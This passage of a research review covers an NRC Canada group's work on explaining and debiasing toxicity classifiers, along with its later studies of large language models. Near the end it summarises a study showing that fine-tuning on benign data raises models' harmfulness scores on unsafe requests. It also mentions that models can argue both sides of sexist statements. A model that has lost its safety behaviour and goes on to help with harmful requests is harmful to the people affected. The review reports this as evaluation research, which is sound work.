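The sentiment words came from a lexicon by Saif Mohammad, also of the National Research Council. *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance* (Mohammad, 2018) presents ratings of more than 20,000 English words, including how positive or negative each one is. Nejadgholi and colleagues chose 100 adjectives for each of five levels, from very negative to very positive, and put them into the sentence "They are [word]". These sentences contain little besides the sentiment and don't need to be labelled by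 hand. Even a negative one may be harmless, for example if "They are terrible" refers to computers.

For the toxicity label, the TCAV score was 0.87 for very negative words, 0.47 for negative ones and 0 for the rest, as one would hope. The researchers then replaced "They" with the names of groups.

| Subject | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
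| These people | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Women | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Trans people | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Immigrants | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Muslims | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Black people | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Gay people | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Disabled people | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

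For gay people, Black people and Muslims, even very positive words didn't cancel the effect of the group's name. These groups are among those most often mentioned in the training data, so the debiasing attempt should have covered them. Scores for the "sexually explicit" label were between 0.73 and 0.88 for gay people at every level of sentiment, and 0 for every other group.

The problem was the opposite for disabled people. Negative words about them had almost no effect on the toxicity label, and very negative ones had only a weak effect. The researchers suggest adding positive texts about the three over-flagged groups and very negative texts about disabled people to the training data.

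A TCAV score measures how often the toxicity score rises, not how much. The 0.92 for Black people therefore doesn't mean that the classifier would flag 92% of sentences like "Black people are wonderful", or even one of them. For the "They are" sentences, the researchers found that adding a very negative one to a random tweet raised the probability of toxicity by 0.22 on average, and adding a neutral one raised it by 0.01. They give no such figures for the named groups, so the study shows that the classifier treats these groups differently but not how many sentences it wrongly flags as a result.

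The researchers also argue that TCAV detects whether a classifier has learned a concept as one coherent feature. They support this with an experiment on an artificial concept that mixes very negative and very positive words. Adding sentences with these mixed words to tweets raised the predicted probability of toxicity by 0.11, almost as much as the negative words did (0.12). However, the TCAV score was only 0.01 for the mixed concept, compared with 0.47 for the negative words.

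A simpler explanation is that the vectors are again averages of example sentences, so low raw scores can cancel high ones. Suppose half the sentences have raw scores 2 points above the classifier's neutral level and half are 6 points below it. The average is 2 points below neutral, so the TCAV score is 0. Probabilities don't cancel in this way, because the probability of toxicity for a harmless tweet is near zero and can hardly fall further.

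### False global sufficiency

In *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, Nejadgholi and colleagues combined the two lines of work by asking whether a classifier treats a whole concept as sufficient to label a text abusive. Negative emotion words are a real sign of abuse, but they also occur in sentences like "We should admit that in our society, they are oppressed". A classifier that flags such words in any context has learned what the researchers call a false global sufficiency. This mistake is likely to harm people who describe discrimination against themselves.

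The researchers measured it in two ways. One uses a challenge set, a collection of texts that all contain the concept, half of them abusive and half not. They plot the classifier's accuracy on this set against every possible threshold from 0 to 1 and subtract the area under the curve from 1. (This area is different from the AUC used elsewhere in this research.) The result has a simple form:

false sufficiency = ½ − ½ × (average probability for abusive texts − average probability for harmless texts).

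This follows because the share of texts that score above a threshold, averaged over all thresholds, equals the average score. A perfect classifier gets 0, and one that gives both halves the same average probability gets 0.5. But a classifier that gave every text a probability of 0.01 would also get 0.5, even though it would flag almost nothing. So the number indicates over-reliance only if the classifier also flags most of the texts, as all three classifiers in this study did over a wide range of thresholds.

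The other measure, TCAV magnitude, needs no labelled texts. It adds up the directional derivatives that are positive and divides the sum by the number of all input texts:

magnitude = (sum of S(x) over the inputs where S(x) > 0) / (number of inputs).

The researchers also kept the ordinary TCAV score, which they called the direction score. They went back to linear separators and trained each one on 50 concept sentences and 200 random tweets.

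The researchers compared three public RoBERTa classifiers. Civil is the model from the procedural fairness study, Jigsaw was trained on Wikipedia and news comments, and TweetEval was trained on about 12,000 tweets labelled for offensiveness. The first concept was negative descriptions of protected groups. For the challenge set, they took 140 HateCheck sentences like "[group] are disgusting" and 140 like "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting".

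For the concept vectors, the researchers filled "[group] are [word]" with words for disgust and anger from another of the council's lexicons. *Word Affect Intensities* (Mohammad, 2017) introduced this lexicon, which rates from 0 to 1 how strongly a word conveys an emotion. The researchers kept only words rated 0.5 or higher.

They then tested four emotions separately, using new challenge sets about unprotected groups, such as doctors and football players, and vectors derived from sentences of the form "They are [word]".

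| Concept | Challenge set: Civil | Challenge set: Jigsaw | Challenge set: TweetEval | Magnitude: Civil | Magnitude: Jigsaw | Magnitude: TweetEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative words about protected groups | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Disgust | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Anger | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Sadness | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
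| Fear | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

Nejadgholi and colleagues conclude that the two measures lead to similar judgements. If so, developers would not have to write challenge sets. TweetEval does stand out on both measures. It scored 0.50 on the protected groups, which means that it gave hateful sentences and objections to them the same average probability.

Beyond that, the measures agree poorly. For anger, Civil and TweetEval score almost the same on the challenge set (0.35 and 0.36), but their magnitudes are 0.02 and 0.17. For all four emotions, Civil does worse than Jigsaw on the challenge set and better on magnitude. For both classifiers, disgust has the highest magnitude and the lowest challenge-set score. The agreement is therefore only that the same one of three classifiers stands out on both measures, which would happen a third of the time by chance. The five rows aren't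 independent confirmations, because they all involve the same three models.

Magnitude also depends on the scale of a classifier's raw scores. Doubling every raw score would double the magnitude without changing which texts the classifier ranks as most abusive. The researchers partly guard against this by comparing each concept with random tweets run through the same classifier.

The instability of linear separators also affects that comparison. In the test on protected groups, random concepts had high direction scores, with standard deviations of 0.4, so a high direction score is weaker evidence than it seems. For Civil, the finding depends on the method. Averaged vectors gave a score of 0.87 for very negative words in "They are [word]", but the separators gave 0.48 for disgust and 0.26 for anger in the same template, neither significantly different from random. The word lists differ, but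 probably not enough to explain the gap.

The researchers warn that their scores are only for comparing classifiers and that a good score doesn't rule out overreliance. The Jigsaw classifier, for example, scored no higher in magnitude for negative words about protected groups than for random tweets, but it still flagged most of the sentences objecting to such words.

Explanations may not be reliable enough even for comparing classifiers. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested 16 variants of word-level explanation methods, including a version of SHAP, on hate speech detection. The best were good at finding biased predictions within one model. One of these removes a word and records how the prediction changes, which is close to a test of necessity. But no method reliably picked out the fairest of several models. Swapping one group's name for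 another's in a few hundred texts and measuring the change in the prediction worked better, and usually took less computing. The same swap would be an obvious benchmark for concept vectors, which Wang and colleagues didn't test.

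## What the work contributes to trustworthy AI

The researchers see necessity and sufficiency scores as a step towards transparent AI, and updating classifiers with concept vectors as a step towards safe and fair AI. These goals come from eight principles that Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser adopted in *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020). Harvard's Berkman Klein Center had found them in 36 documents on ethical AI from governments, companies, professional associations and advocacy groups. The principles cover fairness, transparency (which includes explainability), safety, privacy, accountability, human control of the technology, the professional duties of developers and respect for human values.

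### What the goals mean for abuse detection

Kiritchenko and colleagues describe the aim of fairness research mainly as equal accuracy for all parts of the population. They cite a finding that some leading toxicity detectors were 1.5 times as likely to label posts by Black writers offensive. The researchers' own methods can't detect this kind of bias because they test how a classifier treats texts about a demographic group, not texts by its members.

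The survey treats both kinds of error as safety risks, since missing an insult leaves someone exposed to abuse and wrongly flagging a comment restricts someone's speech. A mismatch between training data and real use is also a safety risk, so the group's work on new kinds of abuse is relevant to safety. Safety also includes robustness against deliberate evasion. In one study the survey cites, adding a word like "love" to an abusive comment was enough to change a classifier's decision.

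Developers need explanations to find faults, and users need them to understand decisions. In 2020, for example, Facebook's moderation system removed harmless advertisements by small businesses, whose owners didn't know why and so couldn't prevent it from happening again. Many studies report accuracies of around 80%, so about one decision in five is wrong. Explainability supports human control over these systems because people can only appeal a decision effectively if they know the reason for it.

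The group's explanation studies mostly serve developers. The researchers left for future work the use of necessity and sufficiency scores to inform end users. They also concede that explanations can help people evade a classifier.

### Changing the labels

In *Towards Ethics by Design in Online Abusive Content Detection* (2020), Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi argued that developers should address these goals before they train a model, when they define and label abuse. They proposed replacing the choice between "abusive" and "harmless" with two separate judgements.

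Annotators first record what a text is about, such as an individual, an identity group or something associated with a group, like a religion. They do this for harmless texts too, so that a dataset can include enough harmless remarks about each group. Next, they compare the severity of four or five texts at a time, picking the most and the least abusive. For N texts, this takes between 1.5N and 2N sets, so with four texts per set, each text appears in six to eight sets on average. Texts that annotators often pick as the most abusive get high severity scores.

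The report illustrates this with invented scores from 0 to 1. A profane remark about a bad film gets 0.5, while a claim that being transgender is a sign of mental illness gets 0.8, though it contains no swear words. A dataset labelled this way would teach a classifier to distinguish rudeness from abuse. Each platform could set its own threshold, and the predicted target and severity would serve as a basic explanation of a decision.

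Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi proposed this but had not yet tested it. The group's later explanation studies used existing datasets and classifiers instead. The scores are also relative to the dataset. A text that scores 0.5 in a mild dataset might score 0.2 in a harsher one, so researchers couldn't simply merge the two datasets. A scale also wouldn't settle disagreements about what is abusive, since two communities may rank the same texts differently. Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi recommend involving annotators from the targeted communities, but warn that reading abuse directed at their own group can distress them considerably.

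### Do explanations make classifiers fairer?

Researchers often justify work on explanations by saying it will help make models fairer. In *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models*, Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2022) checked how often explanations had been used this way. They searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics papers, for work that cites common explanation methods and contains the words "fair", "fairness" or "bias". They describe only three papers from this search that applied an explanation method to social or political bias, two of them to just a few examples. They added four studies from outside the search, including their own on necessity and sufficiency. The search therefore missed more relevant papers than it found, but even several times as many would be few for such a common justification.

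Almost all of the seven studies used local explanations, because most explanation methods for text are local. Most of the studies were about hate speech or toxicity, probably because hate speech usually mentions its target and, as Balkır and colleagues note, it's easier to tell whether a text is about a group than whether a member of the group wrote it.

The review names several barriers to wider use. With local explanations, someone has to choose which texts to examine, and usually has to suspect a bias already. If an explanation reveals a problem, it doesn't show how many other texts are affected. People may also fail to recognise a bias. For example, if a classifier wrongly flags a reclaimed slur (an insult that a group has adopted for itself), the decision can look justified to someone who doesn't know this usage. Developers can also manipulate some explanations to hide a model's reliance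 on characteristics such as gender, a practice researchers call fairwashing.

Other barriers are conceptual. Many biases reflect real patterns, such as the unequal numbers of men and women in some occupations, but some explanation research treats bias as an accidental pattern in the data. Explanations can't show whether a model should reproduce these real patterns. Most fairness measures concern outcomes, while explanations describe how a model reaches them. Without a clear definition of a fair process, researchers mostly check whether a model uses words such as gendered pronouns. This implies that an ideal model would ignore group membership, which makes little sense for hate speech detection because the target is part of what makes a text hateful.

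Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023), in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, tested whether improving a classifier's fairness also improves its explanations, and vice versa. They trained RoBERTa classifiers to identify medical occupations from short biographies and to predict from European court cases which human rights article a state had violated. Some training methods were meant to increase fairness, which they measured as equal F1 across groups. Others were meant to produce better explanations, such as ones that match the passages people would pick as relevant.

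Improving a classifier's explanations did not reliably make it fairer, or vice versa. On the court cases, the explanation methods raised the match with the dataset's reference passages from 48.8% to between 50.9% and 57.1%, but the difference in F1 between cases against Eastern European and other states grew from 0.2 points to between 0.6 and 2.5. On the biographies, three of the five fairness methods increased the difference between men and women. The most successful one halved it from 2.0 points to 1.0, but the match with human explanations fell from 52.0% to 49.4%.

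Brandl and colleagues conclude that fairness and explainability are independent. They base this strong conclusion on at most nine training methods per dataset and differences of a few points. The court test set had only 500 cases, and if its mix matched the training data, about 100 of them were against states outside Eastern Europe. The experiment also didn't test the Canadian group's intended use, in which a developer uses an explanation to find a bias and then corrects it. But the experiment undermines the assumption that a more explainable model will also be fairer.

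Many practitioners aren't satisfied with explanation methods either. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 people from industry and universities, and 11 of them said the methods they used were not sufficient for their goals. The most common methods were SHAP, which eight interviewees used, and LIME, which seven used. Interviewees complained about how much computation the methods needed, the lack of accepted ways to evaluate an explanation, and explanations that made sense to specialists but not to clients. The researchers had contacted 94 experts, so those who agreed to talk may not be typical.

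### How far global methods answer these doubts

In their study of sentiment, Nejadgholi and colleagues cite the 2022 review and present concept vectors as a way to address the main problem described there. A TCAV score describes how a classifier responds to a concept across many inputs, so a developer doesn't have to generalize from single examples. The study also offers a more useful definition of procedural fairness than ignoring group membership. A classifier may react to group names, but it should use sentiment in the same way for all groups.

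A developer must still name the groups and concepts in advance, as the researchers acknowledge. Their study covered the seven groups in HateCheck, which don't include poor people. A year later, in *Aporophobia* (2023), Kiritchenko, Curto and colleagues found hostility towards the poor on social media and argued that existing datasets and models were inadequate for dealing with it. A concept vector could have exposed this weakness only if someone had already thought to test for it.

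Another limitation is that TCAV needs access to at least some of a model's internal layers, so an outside auditor can't apply it to a classifier available only as an online service. Necessity and sufficiency need only the classifier's outputs, but they require many rewritten versions of each text, which won't satisfy practitioners who already find that explanations take too many resources. The interviews with practitioners don't show whether concept vectors would suit them better, since none of the methods they reported used concept vectors.

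Global scores are also of little use to someone appealing a decision. A high TCAV score for positive words about Black people might explain why a platform should replace its classifier, but not why the platform removed a particular comment.

The largest gap is that the researchers did not test whether their findings could be used to make a classifier fairer. They showed that concept vectors can point to possible unfairness, and they suggested training texts to correct the biases they had found. But they did not retrain a classifier with those texts, as they had done using the Degree of Explicitness.

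### The move to large language models

Since 2023, the group has increasingly studied models that write text. Some of this work follows from the survey, which recommended responses to abuse other than deleting it, such as counter-narratives. In *Challenging Negative Gender Stereotypes* (2024), Nejadgholi, Fraser and colleagues asked men and women to rate machine-written replies to stereotypes. The most successful of the eleven strategies were giving contrary facts and pointing out that anyone can have the trait. But participants found many of the replies offensive or implausible, so a platform could hardly post them without review.

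In *Adaptable Moral Stances of Large Language Models on Sexist Content* (2024), Guo, Nejadgholi and colleagues found that all eight large language models they tested could use moral reasoning both to criticise and to defend sexist statements. Nejadgholi warns on her website that people could easily misuse such models to justify harmful language, but adds that the models' arguments might help people understand where harmful beliefs come from.

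In *Projects*, Nejadgholi lists this study under "Explainability", next to the papers on concept vectors, but the two kinds of explanation are very different. A concept vector is supposed to reveal what influences a model's decision, while the language models in this study wrote arguments about a statement. If a model can argue convincingly for either side, its argument is weak evidence of how it would reach its own decision. Nejadgholi has since worked on verbal explanations more generally. In a talk in April 2025, she cautioned that badly designed ones can mislead, and that July she presented a taxonomy of them at a workshop on AI governance.

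### Fine-tuning and safety

The group's most detailed safety study so far is about fine-tuning. Companies often fine-tune general language models, and earlier research had found that this can weaken the models' safety training even if the new data are harmless. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, asked how reliably researchers can measure this effect. According to Nejadgholi, the National Research Council did the work on behalf of the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

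The researchers fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B from Meta and Mistral-7B-v0.3 from the French company Mistral. They used two general question-and-answer datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, with 14,624 examples from each and no safety-related questions. They trained each model on each dataset with five different random seeds, which determine chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. Each training run made five passes through the data, and the researchers saved a copy of the model after each one. This produced 100 copies, and a control experiment with the Llama model produced another 50.

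They then gave the models 440 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a test that covers 44 kinds of risk, including hate speech, crime and unqualified medical advice. The harmfulness score is the share of requests for which another language model judged that the answer gave substantial help.

Fine-tuning substantially raised the score for both models on both datasets, but the size of the increase depended partly on chance. After four passes through Dolly, the Llama model scored from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests. Repeated tests of the same copy also gave different results when the model's answers included some randomness. A researcher who trains one model with a new safety measure and one without it could therefore mistake a chance difference for an improvement.

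The control experiment tested whether the content of the data or the process of fine-tuning was responsible for the harm. The researchers kept the questions but replaced the answers with ones the Llama model had written. Fine-tuning on these did much less harm, and one pass through the Dolly questions made the model slightly safer. The new content therefore seems to matter more than the process.

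Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, meaning already trained to follow instructions, but the names and links they give belong to the versions without this training. If they used those versions, fine-tuning may mainly have taught the models to answer questions of any kind, including harmful ones, rather than weakening existing safeguards. The finding that scores vary between seeds would still hold. Both models are also very small by current standards, so the figures are weak evidence of how much fine-tuning would affect today's leading models.

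The study's one direct link to the group's earlier research is its use of a toxicity classifier. For requests to produce hate speech, the researchers also scored the answers with Google's Perspective, assuming that hateful text gets a high score. Fine-tuning made the Mistral model's answers more toxic on average, and some of them extremely so, but the Llama model's average changed little. Low scores are hard to interpret if Perspective shares the weakness that the group found earlier in other classifiers, because the answer could be either harmless or implicitly hateful.

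### Tests for the Canadian AI Safety Institute

The council also represents the institute in joint tests by the international network of AI safety institutes. In early 2025, the council covered Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu in a multilingual test of language models led by Singapore's institute. A later exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with some independence. Nejadgholi worked on the Farsi part of both. She also describes several current projects with the institute on measuring and reducing safety risks in AI applications.

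### What carried over from the earlier research

Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko worked on both the classifier research and the language model studies. Their basic question is still how a model behaves outside the conditions it was built for, but their methods have changed considerably. The fine-tuning study measures safety by what a model writes, and the moral reasoning study relies on human and automatic ratings of the models' texts. Neither uses concept vectors or necessity scores.

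*Projective Methods for Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Language Models* (2024), by Dawkins, Nejadgholi and colleagues, is the later work most closely related to concept vectors. Projection methods find a direction that represents gender in a model's representations and remove it. In tests on BERT, this could reduce bias both in the model's predictions of whether one sentence follows another and in a later application. But reducing bias in one didn't necessarily reduce it in the other, so a developer has to check for bias in the application itself.

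The methods probably changed partly because many large language models are available only as online services, which rules out concept vectors. But anyone can download the Llama and Mistral models in the fine-tuning study, so that limit doesn't apply to them. A vector for "harmful request" might have shown whether a fine-tuned model no longer recognises such requests or recognises them and answers anyway, since the two faults could need different repairs.

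Language models also let developers try to detect a new kind of implicit abuse by describing it in a prompt, instead of collecting thousands of labelled examples. Curto, Kiritchenko and colleagues used them this way in *The Crime of Being Poor* (2024) to search for social media posts that associate poverty with crime, a stereotype that people can express without rude words. Language models gave mixed results as detectors in the 2026 tests discussed earlier, but those tests combined explicit and implicit abuse, so they don't show how well the models detect the implicit kind.

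The group is still building data that could help answer this. For *Tackling Social Bias against the Poor* (2025), Curto, Kiritchenko and colleagues collected English tweets from five world regions. They labelled tweets that express hostility towards poor people separately from tweets that report or criticise such hostility, a distinction the older classifiers often missed.
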